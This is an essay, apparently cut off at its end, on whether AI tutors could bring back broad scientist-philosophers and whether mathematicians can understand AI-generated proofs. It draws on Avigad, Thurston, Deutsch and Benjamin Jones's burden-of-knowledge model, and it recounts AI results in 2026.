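# Will AI revive the scientist-philosopher, and can people keep up with machine-made mathematics?

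## The scientist-philosopher, mathematical understanding, and what AI has proved

A scientist-philosopher does, or closely follows, work in several sciences and asks how the results fit together. Such people were prominent in European learning from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth, but by most accounts they have since become scarce. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems will now explain almost any field to anyone who asks, which might let one person work across many sciences again. But in 2026 they also began to prove famous open conjectures faster than mathematicians could absorb the proofs, so even specialists might be left behind.

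Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) is the standard example of the scientist-philosopher. He invented the calculus independently of Newton, designed a calculating machine, and wrote on law, history and what the world is ultimately made of. Henri Poincaré (1854–1912) founded much of topology, found what we now call chaos in the motion of three bodies under gravity, and wrote widely read books on what a scientific hypothesis is. Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) tried, with Alfred North Whitehead, to derive mathematics from logic, and later worked out what relativity and quantum theory imply about matter.

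The Cambridge historian Peter Burke, author of *The Polymath: A Cultural History*, studied a wider class, people learned in many fields whether or not they connect them. Burke separates "centrifugal" polymaths, who gather knowledge without worrying how it fits together, from "centripetal" ones, who look for a unity in it. A scientist-philosopher is a centripetal polymath whose fields include the sciences. The decline of polymaths is usually explained by the growth of knowledge. In the seventeenth century, exploration, experiment, the postal service and the new journals gave polymaths more to learn, but eventually produced more than anyone could read. Over the next two hundred years, learning split between specialists and popularisers. Hoel (2025), in *Polymaths are back from the dead*, quotes Burke as unable to identify any polymath born after 1960. Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, could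 think of a few but agreed with the general point. The cut-off year is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reputation as a polymath takes a lifetime to earn and people born in 1970 were only about fifty when Burke's book came out.

In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a well-known description of what a scientist-philosopher seeks. He wrote that philosophy aims "to understand how things in the broadest possible sense of the term hang together", and he included numbers and duties among those things. Success, he added, would mean knowing one's way around among them all, which he classed as knowing how rather than knowing that. On this view breadth is a skill, and a person does not gain it by owning an encyclopedia or by getting an AI system to write a competent page on any topic. A generalist therefore has to understand several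 fields, not only produce work in them.

### Knowing, following and understanding

The answer then depends on what understanding is, and mathematics is a good place to look because there we can separate understanding cleanly from knowledge. Sawing two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the board? *Are Language Models Puzzle Prodigies?* (2024), a test of AI models on puzzles, credits the problem to the philosopher Max Black.

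A computer can settle the question by search. There are 108 places where a domino could lie. A programmer gives each place a yes-or-no variable, adds the rule that exactly one domino covers each square, and runs a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy every rule. The solver finds none, and it can write out a proof, but nobody would want to read it. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) reports that for a 20-by-20 board the solver Kissat produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses, or single logical statements. Any proof from this description that uses resolution, the standard rule of inference, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Someone who trusts the solver learns that the dominoes will not fit, but not why.

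Two diagonally opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and cannot fit this board. The argument is just as long for the 20-by-20 board, where the counts are 200 and 198.

Anyone who understands this argument can do things that someone with only the search result cannot. In *Tilings*, Federico Ardila and Richard Stanley ask whether strips of four squares in a row can cover a 10-by-10 board. The chessboard colouring doesn't help, because every strip covers two dark squares and two light ones, and the board has equal numbers of each. Instead, the squares can be given four colours, according to whether their row and column numbers are odd or even. There are 25 squares of each colour, but every strip covers either two squares of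 a given colour or none. Twos cannot add up to 25, so the strips cannot cover the board. Someone who understands the first argument can also see that it no longer applies if one dark square and one light square are removed, because the counts then balance. Ralph Gomory proved that dominoes can always cover what remains of an ordinary chessboard in that case.

The difference also appears in the machine's own proofs. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, giving the solver's proof system reusable lemmas and a way of counting (arithmetic modulo 3) shortens the proofs so much that, for large boards, they are shorter than the description of the puzzle. But some facts may have no such reason behind them. *Tilings* also mentions a set of puzzle pieces that fits its region in exactly 2,339 ways, a number found by exhaustive search.

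Between knowing a result and understanding it lies a third condition, which is following the proof line by line. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that needs only school algebra. The number 5 is a sum of two squares (4 + 1), and so is 13 (9 + 4). Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares (49 + 16). This always happens, and one can prove it by multiplying out:

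(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Every step is correct, but the result remains mysterious because the calculation doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from. Avigad's other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Multiplying such a number by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call its norm. A sum of two squares is therefore the norm of one of these numbers. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the theorem follows immediately. The same reasoning also works with a square root of −2 in place of i, showing that products of numbers of the form a² + 2b² have that form as well.

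A century earlier, in a passage that Avigad quotes, Poincaré observed that most people want to know not only whether each inference is correct, but also why the inferences come in this order rather than another. Until they see why, they do not think they have understood.

Avigad, a logician and philosopher of mathematics, proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having a set of abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand groups (a basic structure in algebra) will describe what the student can do: state the definition, come up with examples, recognise a group in an unfamiliar setting and apply the theorems. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree and depends on context, so a student and an expert may both understand groups even though the expert can do much more with them. Avigad accepts this vagueness because ordinary talk about understanding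 is vague in the same way. Following his lead, one can say that a person understands a result if they not only know that it is true but can also explain why it holds, apply it to new cases and see what would break it.

Avigad deliberately sets aside whether the abilities belong to a student, a symbolic program, a neural network or a whole research community. His theory therefore allows that an AI system could understand its own proofs. Even if AI systems do understand mathematics, it remains an open question whether people will.

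The topologist William Thurston held that the point of mathematics was human understanding. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, an essay from the early 1990s, he replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with another: "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" His main example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computation, which caused an argument. Thurston thought that people accepted the theorem but also wanted a proof that a human being could understand.

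Thurston also described how mathematicians pass understanding to one another, a process he found slow and uneven. Within a subfield, one expert can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and sketches. Presenting the same proof in a talk takes an hour, and reading it as a paper of 15 or 20 pages takes a few hours or days. Mathematicians communicate much less across subfields. A general lecture may lose much of its audience within five minutes, and mathematicians give up on learning the basic concepts of neighbouring areas unless they met them as graduate students. Thurston noted that some people know several subfields well and connect them.

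Writers on AI now quote this essay constantly, usually without mentioning what prompted it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had used his work as an example of a great claim whose proof never fully appeared, so he had his own work to defend. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that he had described the understanding a teacher might want to instil in students and had avoided their concern, the reliability of the written record. In 1993 the worry was that mathematicians could have an insight without aful written proof. Machine proofs have reversed the problem, because a proof can now be perfectly reliable before anyone has had the insight.

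### What Lean does

The reliability comes from formal verification, in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows from the stated axioms and definitions. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check in this way. A person or machine states the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics, and then writes the proof. A small core program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows logically from what the kernel already has. Writing proofs this way used to be so tedious that few mathematicians bothered. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, this changed in the summer of 2026, when AI systems became good at autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary written mathematics into a language such as Lean. In September the AI company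 Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. By 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours.

A Lean check establishes that a theorem is true but does not explain why. For the sawn-off chessboard, Lean would accept either a search through every case or the proof that counts colours.

### What AI proved in 2026

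The year's first widely noticed result came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof ("OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026). Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as evidence that AI can make highly significant contributions to research without human direction.

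By July the Jacobian conjecture had also been disproved, at least in three or more dimensions, by a counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable helped to find. According to the conjecture, if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test of being reversible near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that one can verify the counterexample extremely quickly but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force.

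On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that under a smooth outside force they can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, and reports count them differently. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, also use 372, but for the number of open problems addressed. One family can hold several papers. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist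 Lance Fortnow's website, has 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science alone. Torres (2026), in the newsletter *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives a figure of 377, taken from Quanta and described only as "results". The figure of 372 has a clear meaning, and the difference between the two is too small to matter.

Leech and colleagues put the share of fully solved problems at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, while Quanta Magazine counted them for about a third. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in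 mathematics* reports that each result took an average of only about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product that anyone could then buy. OpenAI also promises to fund workshops where people would try to understand the major results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that mathematicians would do all sorts of new things with the ideas in these papers, "if and when" they understood them. Aaronson took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to leave understanding to AI models too.

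One of the October papers was a 199-page partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians consider the most famous open problem. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros of a certain function all lie on one vertical line. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had long known that they lie in a strip around that line, but had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The October proof ruled them out in a quarter of the strip.

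Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form, which covers a large family of related functions. The proof was made with an internal Claude model and consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. There is no paper for people to read. Alpöge's explanation, as Torres reports it, is that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed on 21 November that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis.

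Two more proofs appeared on the same date, both with heavy AI assistance and both about fluids that develop infinite speeds with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ordered the three proofs by how "digested" they were. Digestion is the work mathematicians do to understand a result, explain it and use it. The proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof had a broadly clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was the least digested, and Tao expected its digestion to take some time.

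djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found in early December that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single exception, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release. However, the ranking measures attention rather than depth, and a problem counts as resolved once there is a proof, whether or not anybody understands it.

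### Two separate questions

The decline of the broad thinker and the flood of machine proofs are separate problems. A number theorist could spend five years on the Riemann proof, find out why it works and apply its method to other problems. This person would fully understand a machine result, but might know no more biology or philosophy than before. Someone else could use an AI tutor to gain a real grasp of genetics, economics and the philosophy of mind, and become a generalist, perhaps even a scientist-philosopher, without reading any of the 17 million lines or understanding more of a machine-made theorem than its statement. Good evidence that AI tutors work would therefore show little about whether mathematicians can keep up, and mathematicians could come to understand the Riemann proof without any return of the polymaths.

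The two questions overlap in the case of the Riemann argument. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites via Quanta, judged that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If Thurston was right that mathematicians rarely learn even the basic concepts of neighboring subfields, few people can follow the whole argument, and understanding it may depend on the kind of person he called a bridge.

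## The case that AI will bring back broad thinkers

There are two arguments that broad thinkers could become common again. Erik Hoel blames the disappearance of polymaths on the expertise every field now requires, which AI might supply. The physicist David Deutsch argued in the 1990s that broad understanding can become easier as science advances, because deep theories replace shallow ones.

### Expertise on demand

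According to Hoel, some thinkers are limited by expertise and others by creativity, and expertise has slowly become the usual limit. In 1870 a polymath could be someone like Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, took photographs, served as a deacon and produced nearly a dozen books on mathematics. Hoel calls expertise the "rate-limiting" factor, a term from chemistry for the slowest step in a chain of reactions, which sets the speed of the whole chain. If expertise is the slow step, making it easier to acquire should release a lot of creativity that now goes unused.

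Hoel's subtitle credits AI with resurrecting the polymath. The diagnosis doesn't establish that by itself, but it would with two more premises:

1. What keeps people from contributing to many fields is a lack of expertise.
2. AI supplies expertise to anyone who asks for it.
3. Expertise supplied by AI can stand in for one's own.
4. So one person can again be at home in many fields.

Premise 1 is Hoel's. Premises 2 and 3 are a reconstruction of what the conclusion requires.

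Premise 1 is only partly true. Newcomers have more and more to learn before they reach the frontier of a field, which economists call the burden of knowledge. But the economist Robin Hanson describes other obstacles in *The promise of polymath LLMs*. Hanson made most of his own contributions by applying knowledge from one field to problems in another. This kind of work gets more productive with age, because someone who knows N fields can look for connections between N(N − 1)/2 pairs of them. Going from five fields to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Yet few people plan such a career. Hanson thinks this is partly because they find it hard to believe that people in other fields know very much.

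Academia doesn't encourage polymaths either. Experts in one field know only the public version of another, and they reject arguments that rely on the version that field's experts use. When academics hold an event on the overlap between two fields, they usually invite the most prestigious people from each and pass over those who specialise in the overlap. If Hanson is right, some would-be polymaths already have the expertise but lack an audience, so giving them more expertise won't help.

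Premise 2 has become much easier to defend since Hoel wrote in February 2025. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. Raju and a colleague collected 50 problems with unpublished solutions, each of which would take a top physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the testers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in those solutions, and its score rose to 49 out of 50. Each correct answer took a single prompt and cost less than $3 on average. The problems covered classical physics, quantum field theory, statistical mechanics and cosmology (Chang, 2026, in The New York Times), so they tested breadth as well as skill.

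An AI system can also show a newcomer where to start. Smith (2026) points out in *A golden age of science is coming* that it can show scientists where the frontier of a field lies, which they would otherwise spend years learning through reading and conversation.

AI may be less reliable on questions without a definite answer. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* reports that an AI research system that worked on several sciences was 85% accurate on data analysis and 82% on reviewing literature, but only 57.9% on interpretation, where it had to work out what the results meant together. The system is older than the current models, so the gap may have narrowed, but interpretation is the part of the work that a scientist-philosopher cares about most.

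### Borrowed expertise

Premise 3 is the weakest. In the spring of 2026 an amateur mathematician, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem by Paul Erdős, and the model solved it, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The problem, from 1966, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, as is true of the primes. People who had tried it before reportedly began by translating it into probability theory. The model did not, but its solution still implied a link between whole numbers and probability, as Terence Tao told Nature. The result did not depend on anything Price later learned about either area, and recognising the connection took someone who already knew both.

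Borrowing does much less harm when the borrower already understands the field. One physicist told Kagan-Kans that he runs his old papers through Astra, about one a day, to look for missed errors, and he can judge what it finds. Another physicist reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. He would have lost little understanding by delegating those pages, since he knew what he was calculating and why. Kagan-Kans thinks physicists might calculate less and think more about concepts. But an economist who obtained the same 500 pages would have the answer with little understanding of it.

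Several people who say that AI has helped them work more broadly fit this pattern. Stephen Gruppetta spent over a decade in a narrow branch of optics before becoming a programming teacher with wide interests. In *Generalist vs Specialist in the After AI Era* (2026), he says that AI lets generalists do more with what they already know, so his claim is about the output of people who are already broad. The scholar behind the blog New Savanna wrote in *Pulling things together about creativity & LLMs* (2026) that chatbots had increased his "sense of intellectual agency" so much that being an outsider became a superpower. But a person can feel able to contribute to a field without understanding it.

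Yang-Hui He, a mathematician and physicist in London, offers a better example. In an interview with Bischoff, *Can AI make mathematics more human?* (2026), he described taking an online course in machine learning in 2017. He then trained a simple neural network on a catalogue of the high-dimensional shapes used in string theory, and found that it could predict some of their properties. Over the next eight years he asked mathematicians in one field after another whether they had data with hidden structure, which led to work with specialists in five areas, including number theory and differential geometry. In his experience, people from different fields who can barely talk to one another find common ground once they start discussing data and patterns. However, he brought the same method to each field and relied on the specialists for the rest. The interview shows that AI can help a person collaborate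 widely, but not how much of the five areas any one of the collaborators came to understand.

A defender of Hoel's conclusion could make a more modest but better argument by giving up premise 3 and saying instead that AI helps people acquire expertise of their own. Chess offers some encouragement, since Kempes and Krakauer (2026) observe in *Science After Super Intelligence* that chess engines became coaches for grandmasters, who still choose their own moves in tournaments. Under this argument, a newcomer still has to learn each field, but does so faster, and how broad a person can become depends on how well people learn from AI.

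### Depth against breadth

Deutsch's argument relies on explanation rather than borrowing. As a small child he heard that learned people in ancient times could know everything that was known, and that nobody could any longer. He refused to believe the second part. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he explains that he hoped to understand everything that anyone understands, not to memorise every fact, such as the names of the 600,000 known species of beetle. Understanding comes from explanations, and a single explanation can cover any number of facts. Nobody could memorise every recorded position of the planets, but many astronomers understand planetary motion as well as anyone does, because they have learned general relativity.

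Deutsch argues that the growth of knowledge can make it harder or easier to understand everything that is known. Some discoveries open up areas that nobody understood before, so there is more to learn. Others replace several theories with one that explains more than all of them together. "Breadth makes it harder; depth makes it easier," he writes, and he thinks the effect of depth is slowly outweighing that of breadth.

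People can stop needing to learn an old theory even if it is true. Roman numerals were once part of how people understood numbers. Today the fact that XIX times XVII equals CCCXXIII is a historical curiosity, and a mathematician who had never heard of Roman numerals could learn some symbols from them but nothing new about numbers. Deutsch uses the word "demotion" for this change, in which a theory that once explained something becomes a mere fact.

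Deutsch's longer example is building. A medieval master builder had a rule of thumb for how thick to make a load-bearing wall, and it could go badly wrong with a new design or material. A modern architect can look up a material's strength and elasticity and use a general theory of materials and structures to calculate the thickness, even for a wall on the Moon. Deutsch claims that the architect understands incomparably more than the master builder without longer or harder training. He gives no figures for this, and one objection is that the architect will probably hand the wall to a structural engineer. Deutsch admits that architecture is still dividing into specialisms, but he is surely right that nobody has to learn the master builder's rules in addition to the theory.

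The example also shows when borrowed expertise is harmless. The architect can look up the strength of an unfamiliar material because he or she knows from theory how to use the number. Deutsch describes an imaginary oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given a design for a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but people would have to work out why and design a better one. Today's AI systems are more useful than the oracle because they can propose the better design and explain it. But someone who accepts the design and skips the explanation understands no more about spaceships than someone who relies on the oracle.

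Medicine shows the difference between the two arguments. Fish (2026), in *Generalist physicians and AI are a comparative advantage*, sees AI as an extraordinary opportunity for generalists, who have lost standing over the past century. Deutsch also expects the role of the medical specialist to shrink, but for a different reason. As biologists find common molecular mechanisms behind dissimilar diseases, a doctor who meets a rare complication can reason from general theory. A generalist who gets the right rule of thumb from an AI system might treat the same patient equally well, but would not know why the treatment should work.

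The German mathematician David Hilbert made a similar point about his own subject in *Mathematical Problems*, his address to a congress in Paris in 1900. At the end, he asked whether one person could still grasp all of mathematics as it grew. He answered that every real advance brings "sharper tools and simpler methods", which make earlier theories easier to understand and replace older, more complicated work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives a small example of what good tools can do: Bessis's own second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are easier still.

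Thurston's account of the subfields of mathematics shows that their specialists no longer understand one another, a fate Hilbert thought mathematics would escape. Its tools did improve, but the subject grew faster. Deutsch may be right that depth will eventually prevail over breadth, but he doesn't measure either, and he accepts that his forecast depends on reality being unified enough for ever deeper theories to exist.

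### How one theory absorbed three

One of Deutsch's examples of depth is the theory of electromagnetism, which unified electricity and magnetism and also incorporated optics.

In the early nineteenth century, electricity, magnetism and light were three separate subjects. Coulomb had measured the force between electric charges, Ampère had worked out the forces between currents, and Fresnel had explained the behaviour of light by treating it as a wave in an elastic medium. In 1831 Michael Faraday linked electricity and magnetism by discovering that a changing magnetic field produces an electric field.

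In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell combined the known laws of electricity and magnetism and added the new idea that a changing electric field also produces a magnetic field. Textbooks justify this with a capacitor, a pair of metal plates separated by a gap. While the plates are charging, current flows along the wires leading to them but not across the gap. Ampère's law gives the magnetic field around a loop from the current that crosses any surface with that loop as its edge. If the loop goes around one of the wires, a flat surface cuts the wire, but a bag-shaped one can pass through the gap, where there is no current. The old law therefore gives two answers for the same field. Maxwell's addition makes them agree by counting the changing electric field in the gap as if it were a current.

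In empty space there are no charges or currents, so only the two effects of changing fields remain. For a wave travelling in the x direction, with its electric field E and magnetic field B at right angles to that direction and to each other, the equations are:

∂E/∂x = −∂B/∂t

∂B/∂x = −μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t

The first is Faraday's discovery and the second is Maxwell's addition. The symbol ∂/∂x means the rate of change from place to place, and ∂/∂t the rate of change over time. The constants ε₀ and μ₀ set the strength of electric and magnetic forces. Taking the rate of change of the first equation along x, and then using the second to replace ∂B/∂x, gives:

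∂²E/∂x² = μ₀ε₀ ∂²E/∂t²

This equation describes a wave that moves at 1/√(μ₀ε₀). Experimenters can find this speed using only charges and currents, and it is about 300,000 kilometres per second. That is the speed of light, so Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

Optics then no longer needed its own foundations. Electromagnetic waves travel more slowly in glass than in air, and the fields on the two sides of the surface have to match. These two facts are enough to derive the angles at which light reflects and bends, and how much of it reflects. Fresnel's formulas still held, but they now followed from Maxwell's theory, and physicists could drop the elastic medium. A student who understands Maxwell's equations still has to look up the properties of glass but doesn't need a separate theory of light.

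The unification also gave people more to learn. Maxwell's equations allow waves of any length. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the late 1880s, and radio engineering later became a specialism. The theory was also complicated at first. Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, and the four that students now learn owe much to Oliver Heaviside's work about twenty years later.

### What AI would have to produce

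Deutsch's argument applies only if AI produces unifying theories of this kind, not just more theorems. A new theorem usually gives a would-be generalist one more thing to learn. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October give generalists more to learn unless some of them make older work redundant. The Riemann proof is not a simplification either. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, Ball (2026) calls its code essentially unreadable by humans.

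But a proof, or even a failed attempt at one, can produce a unifying idea. In the same Paris address, Hilbert recalled how Ernst Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem led him to introduce "ideal numbers". Fermat's problem was very narrow and seemed unimportant, but a generalised form of Kummer's idea became central to number theory and spread into algebra and the theory of functions. The number of theorems that AI systems prove is therefore a poor guide, and counting the concepts that mathematicians take from those proofs and use elsewhere would be more informative.

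So far there is little sign of such concepts. In August 2026 *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described AI as very strong at recombining existing ideas but reported no case yet of it developing a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The essay predates the results of October and November. The Riemann proof draws on so much earlier number theory that it looks like recombination on an enormous scale, though a new framework could also be hidden in it.

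The way people set these problems may also matter. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) notes that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of human work on them. In *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (Simons Foundation, 2026), Tao credits much of AI's success in mathematics to the canonical definitions, mature theories and textbooks that people built over centuries. So AI has benefited from earlier unifications but has not yet produced one, and nobody could have given Maxwell his problem as a precise statement to prove or refute.

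Hanson suggests having an AI system look for unifications directly. It would take two distant fields, check whether what it knows about one contradicts what it knows about the other, replace the conflicting views with a consistent one, and move on to the next pair. Hanson expects many obstacles and mainly thinks somebody should try. In Deutsch's terms, the new view would count as progress only if it explained why the fields had disagreed, and wasn't merely a compromise between them.

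In physics, even a good unifying idea would have to wait for experiments. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics in Canada, told The New York Times that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. Maxwell could calculate the speed of his waves at a desk, but he relied on measured constants, and Hertz needed an apparatus to produce the waves from electric circuits.

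People would then have to learn the new theory. Kempes and Krakauer imagine aliens who land on Earth already knowing everything that scientists hope to discover, and they think learning it all might take generations. Deutsch's argument offers some hope, since a deep theory can be easier to learn than the collection it replaces, but only if the unification takes a form that people can learn. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho has proposed a "polymathic" AI model that would integrate data and knowledge across the natural sciences (*Building an AI Polymath*, 2026). Such a model might make excellent predictions in every science and still leave people with as many separate theories to learn as before.

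## The case that the machine becomes the generalist instead

A model like the one Ho proposes would itself be the polymath, which might give people less reason to become polymaths. Someone who argues this way can agree with Hoel that people lack expertise and that AI can supply it, but still expect the machine to become the generalist.

### Why inventors became narrower

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones gives a precise account of why broad experts are rare. He begins by observing that everyone starts life far from the frontier of knowledge and that the frontier moves. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones points out that a newcomer has to climb up there first, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows.

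The working paper of the same title, Jones (2005), sets out the full model. It treats knowledge as a circle, with electronics on one stretch, biochemistry on another, and so on. Knowledge has a depth, D, which is how much a newcomer must learn to reach the frontier. A would-be innovator picks a place on the circle and a breadth, b, which is the fraction of the circle to master. The amount to learn is b times D, and the cost of learning it is:

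E = (b × D)^ε

The exponent ε sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned.

Once educated, innovators have ideas at random moments, and each idea requires expertise across a stretch of the circle of width k. If k is no wider than b, the innovator can carry out the idea alone. Otherwise the idea needs a team of k/b people, rounded up. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do it.

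Forming a team costs nothing in Jones's model, but innovators still have a reason to be broad. Broader people have more facts, theories and methods from which to build new ideas, and this makes them more productive. Innovators weigh that gain against the cost of learning and end up spending a constant share of their lifetime earnings on education. Each generation therefore studies more as the economy grows and earnings rise, even if the frontier has not moved. The burden of knowledge determines how much of the circle the extra study will cover.

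Suppose ε is 1, so cost is proportional to the amount learned, and innovators earn twice as much as their parents did. They will buy twice as much learning. If knowledge has also become twice as deep, they will be as broad as their parents. If it has become three times as deep, they will be only two-thirds as broad. In that case, a parent who had mastered 30% of the circle could alone carry out an idea spanning 30%, but each child has mastered only 20%, so the same idea takes two of them. In general, if δ is the percentage by which knowledge deepens when productivity rises by 1%, expertise narrows when δ is greater than 1/ε.

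Jones tested the model on American patents, using 2.1 million from 1975 to 1999 that name their inventors.

| What Jones measured | How | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Inventors named on each patent | From 1.70 to 2.25 over the period |
| Age at first invention | Age of inventors whose first recorded patent came after 1985, when they were 25 to 35 | Up about 0.6 years a decade |
| Specialisation | How rarely a lone inventor changes technical field between one patent and the next | Up about 6% a decade |

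Jones also says team size grew 17% a decade, which is faster than those two averages imply. Teams grew in all 36 technical categories, though, so the direction is not in doubt. The other two measures are weaker. Patents don't record birth dates, so Jones looked inventors up on a public-records website. He found about 56,000, roughly 7.5% of American inventors, and they were not a random sample. The specialisation figure leaves out everyone who works in a team, because a team's patent doesn't show which member knows which field.

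The model also predicts that innovators in deeper fields should be more specialized and work in larger teams, but should not study for longer, because people move between fields until the rewards even out. The data fit this quite well. Drug patents had 2.90 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet in 30 of the 36 categories the typical first patent came at about age 29. Jones found the same with other age ranges, although any narrow range leaves the averages little room to differ.

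Famous discoveries show a similar trend. According to NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a summary of another study by Jones, the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their main contribution rose by five or six years over a century. Einstein did his prize-winning work at 26, and only 7% of these contributions came at that age or earlier.

*Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that a new discovery often replaces old knowledge completely, so people may need less education than before. This resembles Deutsch's argument, and Jones's model allows for it. The model does not require D to rise, and Jones describes two ways to escape the burden: a scientific revolution that simplifies what people must learn, and better methods of teaching it. The data suggest only that neither had happened on a sufficient scale by 1999. The data also cover only inventors'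 work, so they don't show whether someone who patents only valves for thirty years also reads philosophy every evening.

### What AI does to the model

Jones does not discuss AI, but in terms of the model, AI could make knowledge deeper by adding to what people must learn, and it could reduce what a person gains from having broad knowledge.

Machines are adding a great deal to science. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who runs Google DeepMind's science programme, reports that the company's AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Another DeepMind system, GNoME, proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Scientists had previously known of about 48,000 stable materials.

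Protein structures, like Deutsch's beetle species, are facts that nobody has to memorise, so they need not add to the burden on scientists. The database may even reduce their work, because a biologist can now look up a predicted structure, while finding one in the laboratory could take years and specialised equipment. This half of the argument therefore depends on machines producing many new theories that do not replace old ones.

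The other half seems to me a more serious threat to the human generalist.

In the model, people spend the fraction β/ε of their lifetime earnings on education, where β is the percentage by which productivity rises when breadth rises by 1%. An AI system that only supplied missing skills would replace teammates and leave β unchanged. If it could also find connections between fields, a narrow researcher could get cross-disciplinary ideas by asking it for them, and β would fall. Suppose AI halves the cost of learning, as Hoel's supporters might hope, but also halves β. The two changes cancel, so someone with the same lifetime earnings ends up no broader than before.

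### How much the machine can combine

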